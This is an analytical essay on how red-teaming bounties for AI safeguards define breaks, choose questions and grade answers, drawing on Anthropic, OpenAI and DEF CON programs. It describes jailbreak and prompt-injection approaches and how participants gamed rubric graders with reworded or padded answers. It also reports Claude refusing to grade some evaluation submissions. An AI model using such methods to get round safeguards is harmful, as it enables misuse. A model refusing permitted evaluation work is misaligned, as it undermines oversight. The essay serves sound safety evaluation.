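# How bounty rules and success criteria shape what human red-teaming of AI safeguards measures

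## What a red-teaming program pays for and what its result measures

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile person does. AI developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pay people to attack the protections on their models, then publish the hours of attack, the number of breaks and the prize money. Those figures depend on the program's terms, such as how it defines a break, how large the prize is and who may enter, as well as on how strong the protections are. Two programs with different terms can therefore get very different numbers for the same system, even though readers tend to take the numbers as a measure of the protections' strength.

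### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. One common safeguard is refusal training, which trains the model to decline certain requests. Another is a classifier, a separate model that checks the user's input or the main model's output and blocks text that looks dangerous. Developers often use both.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt, and others simply use odd capitalization. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post for general readers, noted that researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier, and that the company still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

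Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on all, or nearly all, harmful questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, explains why Anthropic worries about this type most. A non-expert who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon needs help at many separate steps, cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and needs instructions specific enough to follow. A single leaked answer does little for him, but a universal jailbreak in effect gives him a model with no safeguards.

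Sharma and colleagues make the point with a toy model, which they call illustrative, in which a process has N steps and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all of them is 0.6 to the power N, or about 0.6 percent for ten steps. This is not quite the attacker's chance of success, because the attacker gets partial information the rest of the time. The model's weakness is its assumption of independence, since a prompt that works on one question can also work on related ones, with a universal jailbreak as the extreme case.

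### Where safety bounties came from

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying weakness they report. Software companies popularized the practice. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their claims with evidence, says that a bounty gives the finder of a bug a legal and attractive alternative to publishing or selling it. The report recommends that AI developers try bounties for bias and safety problems too.

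Along with the recommendation, Brundage and colleagues warned that a poorly specified bounty could create perverse incentives and pull talented people into the wrong work. They thought some flaws might stay hidden even with a bounty on them, and there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. They also doubted that the analogy with software was exact. A developer might reasonably pay to learn of a flaw it could not readily fix, because users would still benefit from knowing about it.

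The worry about numbers has some later support. Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming contests for AI developers, has about 15,000 members on its online chat server. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are able and willing to attack the leading models now that the work is more technical. He gave no figure for the skilled group, and his company earns its money by recruiting such people, but his explanation is plausible. The best performer in the early contests was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Newer tasks, such as planting hidden instructions where an AI agent will find them, require more setup.

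### Four ways of organizing attackers

The simplest arrangement is to hire testers. A contract usually pays for time or finished work, so testers earn the same whether or not the safeguard breaks. Anthropic credits the firms Haize Labs and Gray Swan with red-teaming some of its prototypes. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes work on models without safeguards.

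A private bounty pays for success, but only to people the developer has admitted. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in private campaigns on particular types of harm, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all five biosafety questions answered from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the campaign an ongoing private program and raised the reward to $50,000.

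Public contests drop most of the vetting. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic held a smaller event in February 2025. It put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants.

Government and specialist testers bring expertise, and often access, that outsiders lack. Britain's state-backed AI Security Institute tests models alongside their developers and shares its findings so that they can strengthen their safeguards. It has no power to approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains. Some of its best-known results don't measure safeguard strength. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’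 British cybersecurity test* describes a December 2026 result in which two OpenAI models completed a simulated attack on a company network. The institute ran that test without the usual safeguards, so it measured what the models could do, but not how hard it is to make a guarded model do it.

SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, tests models with safeguards both on and off. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several configurations of an OpenAI model in the weeks before release. With the outer classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests on one benchmark of hazardous tasks, where earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request, so testing only the finished product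 would have missed the weakness. Much of the testing used automated benchmarks, though SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand.

The same people move between these arrangements. Gray Swan invites its best contestants to do paid testing, and Anthropic's 2024 private bounty drew professors and newcomers as well as experienced contractors.

### Anthropic's 2024 bounty

That bounty is among the best documented of these programs. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced it as invitation-only and run with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for other firms. Anthropic already had a bounty for safety problems in its released models, but the new one covered a safeguard it had not yet deployed, a prototype system of classifiers around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

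Participants had two months and a list of ten target questions. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get all ten answered. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, scaled to the number of questions answered. It paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak, though some reports got several of the questions answered.

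### From the rules to the reported number

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues reported 183 active participants. A participant counted as active after making at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. A looser or stricter definition would have changed that number.

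Money and feedback affect how long people keep trying. The sliding scale paid for partial success, so a red-teamer with three answers had a reason to submit them and perhaps to continue. It may also have given less reason to perfect an attack. Anthropic counted a question as answered once the output reached half the score of a typical answer from the unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues concede that people might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives.

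The rules also affect which attacks people try. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and, for most of the program, allowed one retry after telling them which answers had passed. Participants under these rules will sensibly look for answers the grader accepts, which may not be the answers a weapon-maker would want.

Participants then decide whether to submit what they found. Someone who gets one weak answer after an evening's work may not bother to write it up. The published results therefore cover only the attempts that participants reported and cannot show what share of all attempts succeeded.

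Finally, the developer decides which reports to count. Anthropic received 113 reports. HackerOne's reviewers marked 17 as not applicable, and Anthropic removed nine more for attacking the wrong subject area and two because a resubmission had replaced them. That left 85 for the analysis. These exclusions all look reasonable, but together they removed about a quarter of the reports.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later Anthropic paper, uses a different counting rule and reports the rate of serious breaks per thousand queries. A serious break needs passing answers to more than five of eight target questions, so an attack that failed on two would count as a success, though it would have fallen short of universal in the 2024 program. The query count leaves out queries from users whom the classifiers refused 5 percent of the time or less, because those users may not have been red-teaming.

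### What a null result can mean

The natural reading of a null result, where a program ends with no qualifying break, is that the safeguard is strong. There is good evidence that the 2024 prototype was. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the program's queries against several versions of the system. A model with refusal training alone gave passing answers to about 14 percent of them, and adding both classifiers cut that to 0.5 percent. But with this protection, the prototype also refused roughly 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product.

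But a null result can also come from too little effort. Three thousand hours divided among 183 people is about 16 hours each over two months. The February 2025 contest shows that the result can depend heavily on when testing stops. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so a five-day contest would have produced a null result for the same system.

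When Sharma and colleagues examined the highest-scoring reports from 2024, they found that red-teamers had mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others drew out very long answers that earned points through volume. The experiment on sampled queries is consistent with this, because even the unguarded model gave passing answers to only about 16 percent of them. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low rate to rewording that had changed the meaning of the questions, though some of the queries were presumably just the opening messages of longer conversations. If rewording is the explanation, a fair part of the red-teamers' hours tested the scoring system, and fewer hours went into serious attacks than the headline figure suggests.

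Finally, a program's result may leave out some successful attacks. Of the four participants who got through all eight questions in 2025, Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and two did not meet its criteria. Without the one universal jailbreak, Anthropic could have truthfully announced that nobody had found a clear one, even though three people had obtained detailed answers to every question. In the 2024 program, one report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a deployment error that let up to 128 tokens (word fragments) through after the output classifier had flagged the text. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair if the program tests only the classifiers, but an attacker could still have exploited the error.

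Other successes may never reach the developer, because people who find jailbreaks can publish or sell them instead, the same alternatives that Brundage and colleagues listed for software bugs. A nondisclosure agreement like OpenAI's, which covers every prompt and finding, also gives researchers who want to publish a reason not to take part. A developer with usage logs can search them for jailbreaks that participants did not report, but it has no such record of people who declined to enter.

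## Deciding what counts as a break and which questions to ask

Before a program opens, the developer has to decide what a participant must show to win. Most programs give participants a list of target questions that the guarded model should refuse, with a rule for how many answers they need and how they may get them. Anthropic's 2024 bounty produced no universal jailbreak under the rule used at the time, but the same reports contain nine serious breaks under something close to the rule Anthropic adopted later.

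### The bars in use

The 2024 bounty required one method to get all ten answers, which was stricter than Anthropic's own definition of a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, so an attack that got nine of the ten answers would arguably fit the definition but fail the bounty's test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites that paper for the idea but changes the wording to a "majority" of target queries, and it counts a break as serious if it gets more than five of eight answers.

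"One method" is also hard to define, since few attackers can paste the same text in front of every question. Anthropic's February 2025 contest had one prize for the first person to get all eight answers by any means, and a larger one for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a universal jailbreak as a single input that works consistently. Anthropic used the looser phrase "prompting strategies", which leaves room to adapt the text to each question.

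Someone then had to decide how much participants could adapt a jailbreak. According to HackerOne, two of the four winning teams used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic called another case borderline because the participant had fed parts of the answer to the model to pass the last question, and had substantially changed the prompt to pass some others. Feeding in the answer is a good reason to mark a method down, because a novice would not have the answer. Changing the prompt is a weaker reason, because real attackers can rewrite prompts too. Rewriting should count against a method only if it takes knowledge that a novice lacks.

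OpenAI leaves less to judgment. Its programs have required a single prompt that works on every question when entered in a new, empty chat. Read literally, this rule excludes attacks that build up to a harmful request over several messages, which some of Anthropic's 2024 participants used. An attack could therefore win Anthropic's prize without qualifying for OpenAI's.

The least demanding criterion in use counts a single harmful answer as a break. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that paid for single jailbreak prompts on its first day. The organizers stopped paying for them that evening because participants could mass-produce them.

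### OpenAI's move from ten questions to five

OpenAI changed its test several times within a year. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the main prize for one prompt that got the ChatGPT agent to answer all ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat. Two months later, its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger moderation, the company's checks for prohibited use. Both programs had a separate $10,000 prize for the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts.

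In April 2026, OpenAI cut the list to five questions for GPT-5.5, all biological, and no longer listed a prize for using several prompts. It also limited the test to the model inside Codex Desktop, its coding application. OpenAI's description of the ongoing program it announced in July 2026 mentions a "predefined biosafety challenge" but not the number of questions.

None of the announcements includes a reason for the changes. Five answers are easier to get than ten, and an attack that only has to work in biology may be easier to find than one that also works in chemistry, but the moderation condition makes the test harder. Without results on the same model under both sets of rules, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 2026 test is harder or easier than the first one.

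The moderation condition is sensible because attackers who set off an alarm may lose their accounts, and the developer learns of the attempt. But it combines whether the model gave the answer with whether the company noticed. If the model answers all five questions and moderation flags one of the answers a moment later, the attempt counts as a failure even though the attacker may already have what he wanted. A program that recorded answers and alarms separately would show which part of the protection had worked.

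Dropping the prize for several prompts also deprives OpenAI of some information. A real attacker would hardly mind using three prompts to cover the list, but a team that needs three can now hope only for a discretionary award, so it has less reason to finish the work and report it.

### The case for requiring every answer

The argument for a demanding bar depends on the attacker being a non-expert, and Sharma and colleagues use a toy model to quantify how much a safeguard hinders such a person. They assume a step succeeds 95 percent of the time if the attacker has an answer as detailed as the unguarded model's, 50 percent of the time with half that detail, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. Someone facing the safeguards gets a detailed answer 60 percent of the time, as before, and a partial one the other 40 percent.

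The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77 percent, compared with 95 percent for an unguarded model. The attacker's chance of completing N steps is 0.77^N with safeguards and 0.95^N without. Over ten steps, that is about 7 percent versus 60 percent, an eightfold reduction. Over fifty steps, the reduction is about 36,000-fold by this arithmetic. Sharma and colleagues, who drew random samples from the model, report a median of about 100,000.

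The 60 percent comes from the most successful participant in the 2024 bounty, whose reports together got six of the ten questions answered in full detail. Sharma and colleagues think this overstates what an attacker could do, because the bounty told participants which answers had passed, the grading had flaws, and the figure describes the best of more than a hundred people. The 40 percent is also a high estimate, since it rests on the assumption that every remaining step yields at least a partial answer. If those steps yielded nothing useful, the ten-step figure would fall from 7 percent to about 0.5 percent.

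Other simplifications make the safeguard look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a novice's ability to go back after a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. The very large reductions also require very long processes. With five steps, the same assumptions give 27 percent with safeguards and 77 percent without, less than a threefold difference. The model therefore supports a universal bar much more strongly for long, difficult projects than for harms that take only a few steps.

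### Willison's objection

On the day Anthropic announced its results, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal in a blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*. He was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection.

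The research paper answers part of this objection. The program paid for partial success on a sliding scale, and Sharma and colleagues published the partial results. Anthropic's blog post made the program sound all or nothing because it mentioned a reward only for a universal jailbreak. The rest of the objection is about the headline, which reported only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

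Willison's point is strongest for attackers who are not novices. A trained chemist who can manage nine steps but is stuck on the tenth needs only one answer. The argument for universality leaves this person out because it is about raising non-experts to the level of experts. That may be the right priority if many more potential attackers lack training than have it, but failing to find a universal jailbreak is then no evidence about whether the chemist could get that one answer.

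The objection also applies to a novice who has other sources. Under Sharma and colleagues' assumptions, if a jailbreak gives full answers for six steps of a ten-step process and nothing for the other four, the attacker has a 5 percent chance of completing each unanswered step without other help. His chance of finishing is then about five in a million. If textbooks or another AI system raise his chance at each of those four steps to 50 percent, his chance of finishing is almost 5 percent, ten thousand times higher. The danger of a partial jailbreak therefore depends heavily on what else the attacker can get, which a count of answered questions does not measure.

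But counting a single answer as a break would be a poor way to measure a safeguard. In more than 30 of the 2024 reports, the attack got the easiest question answered, so the prototype would have counted as broken under that rule. A model with only refusal training presumably would have too, so Anthropic could not have learned from those results that its classifiers helped, although other tests showed that they helped a great deal. The better response to Willison is to keep the demanding standard and publish how far every attack got, so that readers who worry about a different attacker can apply their own standard.

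### Scoring the 2024 reports again

Sharma and colleagues published enough information to do this for the 2024 bounty. They scored each answer on whether it had at least half as much detail as the unguarded model's answer, and on whether it had a similar amount. They also combined each participant's reports, on the reasonable ground that an attacker can use more than one jailbreak.

| What counts | Level of detail | Result in the 2024 bounty |
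|---|---|---|
| One report answers all ten questions | Half | No reports |
| One report answers at least seven | Half | Nine reports |
| One report answers at least six | Full | No reports |
| One person's reports, combined | Full | At most six questions answered |
| Everyone's reports, combined | Half | All ten questions answered |

The nine reports with at least seven answers out of ten are the nearest equivalent to the high-risk vulnerabilities in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which required answers to more than five of eight questions. Five of eight is 62.5 percent, and seven is the smallest number out of ten that exceeds it. The match is rough because more than five of eight also means at least six, or 75 percent. Matching that figure would require eight answers out of ten, which some of the nine reports may not have had.

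Together, the participants passed every question, since even the most resistant one had passing answers in four reports. A group that shared its methods would therefore have had half-detail answers to the entire list. This is better evidence for Willison's view than anything he cited, but it is easy to miss because the paper's main finding is that nobody succeeded.

The nine reports are hard to take at face value, however, because many high-scoring answers came from the rewording and padding that misled the graders. Anthropic's researchers judged a number of these answers much less useful than their scores suggested. The results at full detail fit that judgment, since nine reports had seven or more answers at half detail but none had more than five at full detail. The nine probably include some real weaknesses and some good scores for useless text, but the proportions are unclear from the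 published figures.

The rates a reader calculates also depend on which total number of reports they use. Sharma and colleagues state the null result for all 113 reports, but their breakdown covers only the 85 left after the exclusions. The null result holds for both totals, because none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. But nine reports are 8 percent of 113 and almost 11 percent of 85. The exclusions also depend on the success criterion. A program that paid for any harmful answer might have kept the reports that Anthropic removed for attacking the wrong subject area.

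Anthropic's later campaigns show the same sensitivity. Against the oldest system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants found 13 attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered, but only four got all eight. Against its immediate successor, the numbers were two and one. Participants found five high-risk attacks against a third system. The paper reports that none got every question answered in detail similar to the unguarded model's, so the bounty's count of universal jailbreaks was zero. A footnote adds that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

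### How many questions to ask

If an attack has the same chance of getting each question answered, and success on one question doesn't affect the others, the chance of getting all of them answered is the single-question chance raised to the power of the number of questions. Unless success on each question is certain or impossible, that chance falls with each added question. The chance of getting at least six of eight answered is the sum of the chances of getting exactly six, exactly seven and all eight.

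| Chance per question | Ten of ten | Eight of eight | Five of five | At least six of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 8% | 32% |
| 80% | 11% | 17% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 60% | 66% | 77% | 99% |

Against the same safeguard, an attack that works 80 percent of the time would pass a five-question test three times as often as a ten-question test. It would meet Anthropic's high-risk bar more than seven times as often as the bar in the 2024 bounty.

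Like the toy model, the table assumes independence, so it exaggerates the effect when the same disguise works for many requests. In the extreme case, 80 percent of attacks would work on every question and 20 percent on none. The pass rate would then be 80 percent under all four bars, and a longer list would not make the test harder. A short list may therefore be enough to recognize a universal jailbreak.

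Differences in difficulty between questions have the opposite effect, lowering the chance of getting all ten for the same average. If every question has an 80 percent chance, the chance of getting all ten is 11 percent. If nine questions each have an 88 percent chance and one hard question has an 8 percent chance, the average is still 80 percent, but the chance of getting all ten is only 2.5 percent. The 2024 results may reflect this, since several reports contained most of the answers and none contained all of them. But participants chose which attempts to submit and most could retry, so the results are not a clean test.

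### Which questions to ask

In the 2024 bounty, four reports contained passing answers to the hardest question and more than 30 contained passing answers to the easiest, or roughly 5 percent and 35 percent of the reports analysed. If participants must get every answer to win, at most four of those reports could have qualified, however well participants did on the other nine questions. One unusually difficult question can therefore produce a null result almost by itself.

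Whether that is a fault depends on the question. A safeguard that withholds an answer a weapon-maker needs has done something valuable, but the null result means much less if the question is difficult only because its wording happens to trigger the classifier. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered to gain real help.

That advice is hard to follow completely, because the questions must also be safe to hand out. Sharma and colleagues call their ten questions non-infohazardous, meaning that the questions themselves do not reveal dangerous information. A question can reveal such information by naming an obscure material or pointing to the step where most attempts fail. Those may be the questions that matter most to an attacker. A developer who vets participants and requires them to keep the questions secret can presumably include more revealing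 ones than a developer who publishes the list, but hundreds of people may still read them.

After Anthropic published its questions for the February 2025 contest, Willison pasted the first one into R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 answered confidently and added a disclaimer. The question could still be a fair test of whether Anthropic's classifiers blocked what the company wanted them to block. But it is less useful for measuring danger, since an attacker who failed with Claude could have got an answer from R1. A developer could check for this by trying candidate questions on other public models first.

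Developers also have reason to change their lists of questions. People who attack the same questions for months may learn how to get those answers without finding a more general method. Partway through its later campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and let participants practise on the old ones. It also clarified its definition of a universal jailbreak to stress detailed answers that a person could act on. New questions make it harder to win with a method that fits only the old list, but they also make comparisons over time less certain. If the four new questions were harder than the four they replaced, participants would have found fewer high-risk attacks even if the safeguard had stayed the same. Success rates for each question would let readers check whether the new ones were harder.

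### What a program excludes

A developer can also rule out whole classes of weakness. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. Help Net Security reports that the program also excludes general content-policy bypasses with no safety or abuse impact, as well as problems that are easy to find or already widely known. These rules spare reviewers many trivial and duplicate reports, but the number of accepted reports therefore cannot measure how easily an ordinary user could misuse the model, because the easiest and best-known methods do not count.

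The program does accept cases in which hostile text takes over an AI agent, such as one that browses the web, and makes it do harm or reveal a user's private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. This threshold lets reviewers confirm a report quickly, but an attacker may be satisfied with a lower success rate. An attack that works on 40 percent of tries would fall outside the program, but it has a 92 percent chance of working at least once in five tries if the tries are independent.

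Anthropic has limited which jailbreaks it accepts by subject and by how broadly they work. In an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company said it would also accept reports of universal jailbreaks for the misuses that concern it under ASL-3, a tier of its safety rules for more capable models. These misuses include biological threats. Neither a jailbreak that worked on a single biological question nor a universal jailbreak for writing fraudulent emails would fit that description. A lack of reports under this offer would therefore be no evidence about whether either kind of jailbreak exists.

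### Evidence of a general flaw

These criteria all depend on counting answers. The contest that McGregor and colleagues describe instead judged participants on whether they could show that a model systematically failed to behave as documented. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

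The organizers had written ambitious claims about OLMo into its documentation so that participants would have something to disprove. A panel of researchers then judged each report on whether the problem was important, supported by the evidence, and in conflict with the documentation. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts on which the model had behaved well. A collection of successful jailbreaks lacks this safeguard against selective reporting.

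The panel wanted more than one failure because a language model's answers are partly random. Suppose a developer has disclosed that its filter misses 1 percent of harmful prompts. Someone who tries 300 independent prompts has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that gets through, but finding it would teach them nothing new about the filter. To show a flaw, a participant would need to find a group of prompts, such as those in a particular style, that get through much more than 1 percent of the time.

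Most participants did not work this way at first. The panel returned most reports at the first stage of review, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure. During the first day, the organizers added a $50 payment for an interesting single prompt and kept the $500 payment for evidence of a systematic problem. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks that by the end of the day the panel had excluded them from the smaller payment. After that, a jailbreak had to show a more general failure to earn a payment.

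One security engineer's experience suggests that both payments were useful. He first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. He then earned some of the $50 payments and was frustrated again when the rule changed. After several conversations with the panel, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early payments. They recommend that programs aim for systematic flaws while giving limited recognition to single examples. One person's experience is weak evidence for that recommendation, but the number of single-prompt reports does show how quickly participants respond when the standard for payment is low.

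This criterion suits ordinary reliability problems better than it suits weapons. If a model gives one person a complete and correct answer to a sufficiently dangerous question, 99 refusals of the same question don't matter much. The failure rate becomes the main concern only when the harm is fairly small or fairly common.

The criterion also depends on how the developer describes the system. The panel had expected OLMo's safety filter, WildGuard, to guarantee a refusal whenever it detected a harmful request. While reviewing reports, the panel discovered that the organizers had set up the software to instruct OLMo to refuse but leave the reply to the model. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants did not know about it, so many of their reports described the connection between the two components more than either component alone.

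Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes invented parts of it. The panel accepted the flaw and changed the documentation to rule out legal use. The change warned responsible users but did not stop OLMo from answering legal questions.

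## Grading the answers

Once the questions are fixed, a program needs a way to decide whether a model has answered them. An outright refusal is easy to recognize, but long technical replies that contain part of what an attacker wants are hard to grade. Few people are qualified to grade them, and a large program can produce thousands. Anthropic's bounties therefore use rubric grading, in which a language model scores each reply against a prepared list of key information. Sharma and colleagues published the procedure from the 2024 bounty in detail, with examples of how participants beat it.

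### From unguarded answers to a score

The first step is to find out what a full answer contains. Anthropic collected five answers to each target question from a version of the model without safeguards. A language model then listed the key information in each answer, grouping phrases that served the same purpose. For example, two tools that do the same job would go in one group. A typical answer produced 8 to 18 groups.

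The language model then merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping mainly the groups that appeared in most of the answers. Anthropic told it to leave out general knowledge, most safety precautions and any wording from the question, so that nobody could earn points by repeating the question. Each group in the rubric is worth one point, however many of its phrases a reply contains.

Even an unguarded model's answers rarely include everything on the merged list, so Anthropic scored those answers against the list and took the average. Most of these answers covered about two-thirds of the groups. The pass threshold in the 2024 bounty was half the average, rounded up. For example, if unguarded answers average 9.2 points out of 12, half is 4.6, so a participant's answer needs 5 points to pass.

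The threshold is therefore lower when the unguarded model answers less consistently. According to Sharma and colleagues, the average falls when a question is open-ended or the model is unsure, because the five answers then cover different material. If the average on a 12-point rubric were 6 instead of 9.2, a participant would need only 3 points.

The system decodes disguised replies before grading them. Participants often asked the model to answer in another language or in code, since an output classifier may not recognize the result. One language model reads the participant's prompt, works out how the reply might be disguised and writes instructions for decoding it. A second request tells a language model to follow those instructions without adding or correcting anything, because changes might turn a poor answer into a good one. Anthropic also asked participants to submit plain versions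 of their replies. The grader then checks the decoded text for each group on the rubric and adds up the points.

HackerOne's reviewers ran this process with Claude. When a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic retrieved the original exchange from its own records and graded it again, so participants could not win with a reply they had edited or invented.

### How participants beat the rubric

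Sharma and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a question about producing a hazardous substance, where the unguarded average was 9.2 out of 12. In a single prompt that named neither the substance nor its source, one participant asked a harmless-sounding question about processing an ordinary material and requested a long, technical reply. The model produced a general industrial guide that also covered packaging, larger-scale production and waste treatment. The guide scored 8 points, or 87 percent of the unguarded average, which would have met the 75 percent threshold for the "strong pass" bonus in Anthropic's later campaigns.

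Another participant combined the replies to four prompts and scored 5 points, exactly the threshold. All 5 points came from two replies to general questions about laboratory methods. The other two replies matched nothing on the rubric.

Anthropic's researchers read both submissions and judged them less useful for causing harm than an unguarded answer that scored 10. Harmless and harmful laboratory work share many techniques, so a general guide will mention some of the right ones whatever the material. A novice would still not know which of them to use for the hazardous substance, or under what conditions. The rubric could not include wording from the question, which probably made this exploit easier. The question named the substance, so participants lost no points by leaving the name out.

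An answer can pass on length alone because the grader adds points for relevant items and subtracts none for irrelevant or mistaken ones. Suppose a general technical passage has a 20 percent chance of mentioning each of 12 items. One such passage would score 2.4 points on average, and three independent ones pasted together would average 5.9. That is enough to pass a threshold of 5, though no single passage comes close to answering the question.

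Anthropic told the grader to count a keyword even if someone appeared to have hidden it in irrelevant text, and to mention any incoherence only in its explanation. This makes sense because attackers do hide real answers inside innocent text, and a grader that dismissed the whole reply would miss them, but the same instruction also gives credit for padding.

For the automated tests in the same paper, Anthropic added a final step in which another language model read the original question, the reply and the rubric score, then decided whether the reply had answered the question. Anthropic found that separating this decision from the rubric scoring reduced the number of harmless replies marked as harmful. The 2024 bounty did not include this step. It might not have caught the 8-point guide anyway, because Anthropic instructed the model to rely mainly on the rubric and to accept a reply if any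 part of it answered the question.

### What this does to the results

Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers tend to target the weakest component, which in this case appeared to be the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards. They noted that the successful reports did not include some well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers even when the request is openly harmful. Their absence suggests that the classifiers had blocked the direct routes and that participants had looked for other ways to score points.

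The 3,000 reported hours therefore include time spent trying to score well on the rubric. Anthropic estimated the hours from logs of when participants sent queries, and those logs aren't enough to tell whether a participant wanted a dangerous answer or just a high-scoring one.

Nobody knows how much time went to each of the two activities, which are hard to separate. In most reports, participants had reworded the question to get past the input classifier, so they were responding to a real obstacle. If they reworded it until it was harmless, the classifier correctly let it through, but the grader could still record a success against the safeguard.

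The lenient grading makes the null result more impressive, because no report passed on all ten questions even with this help. But it also weakens the result by giving participants less reason to look for more dangerous answers.

Grading errors can even make a safeguard worse, because developers train classifiers on successful attacks. Anthropic also used a language model to invent attacks, and many of the supposedly successful ones had not produced an answer to the question. Classifiers trained on these attacks did worse on Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each reply with an answer given without safeguards, checking the reply's accuracy, relevance and coverage, before using the attack for training.

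In later campaigns, Anthropic kept the half-average threshold but gave participants rubrics along with the practice questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this improved the submissions. Participants who have seen what a full answer contains can more easily recognize a useless one. They also learn what kind of item earns points, though not which items are in the rubrics for the live questions.

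### Breaks that the grader misses

Graders also make the opposite mistake. In the February 2025 contest, Anthropic used a simpler method: Claude compared each reply with one from an unguarded model and decided whether they shared enough detail. When Anthropic reviewed the records, it found that Claude had refused to do this for about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent of those for question 4.

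Anthropic did not explain the refusals, but Claude's safety training probably caused them, since it had to read dangerous text. If so, the most harmful answers may have been the most likely to go ungraded. Using a grader without safeguards should help, and Anthropic assumed a rerun with such a model and better decoding when it estimated the errors.

Most of the grader's refusals made no difference to the outcome. Anthropic found that about 1 percent of the refused submissions on question 4 would have passed on a rerun, or about 0.1 percent of all submissions for that question. Across the whole contest, a rerun would have changed 0.26 percent of outcomes, so most of those changes must have come from other questions or from submissions that the grader had scored rather than refused.

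An error rate of 0.26 percent is low for a contest in which people could resubmit, as most of those affected did. But only four people passed all eight questions, so one wrong decision on the last question could have changed the headline result by a quarter. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed question 7 but not question 8.

Rubrics can also miss breaks even when the model doesn't refuse. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have produced both false positives and false negatives. For example, a correct answer could score badly if it used a different approach from the five unguarded samples, because the rubric would contain few of its steps.

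Replies that a classifier cuts off partway through are also hard to grade. In its tests on stored jailbreaks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as blocked if the classifier flags the exchange at any point. A user might have read most of the answer by then, and the paper acknowledges that this rule may understate how often attacks succeed.

### Graders that accept nonsense

Researchers who publish new jailbreaks have often used much cruder grading than Anthropic. Many counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects reported success rates in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Yong and colleagues had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

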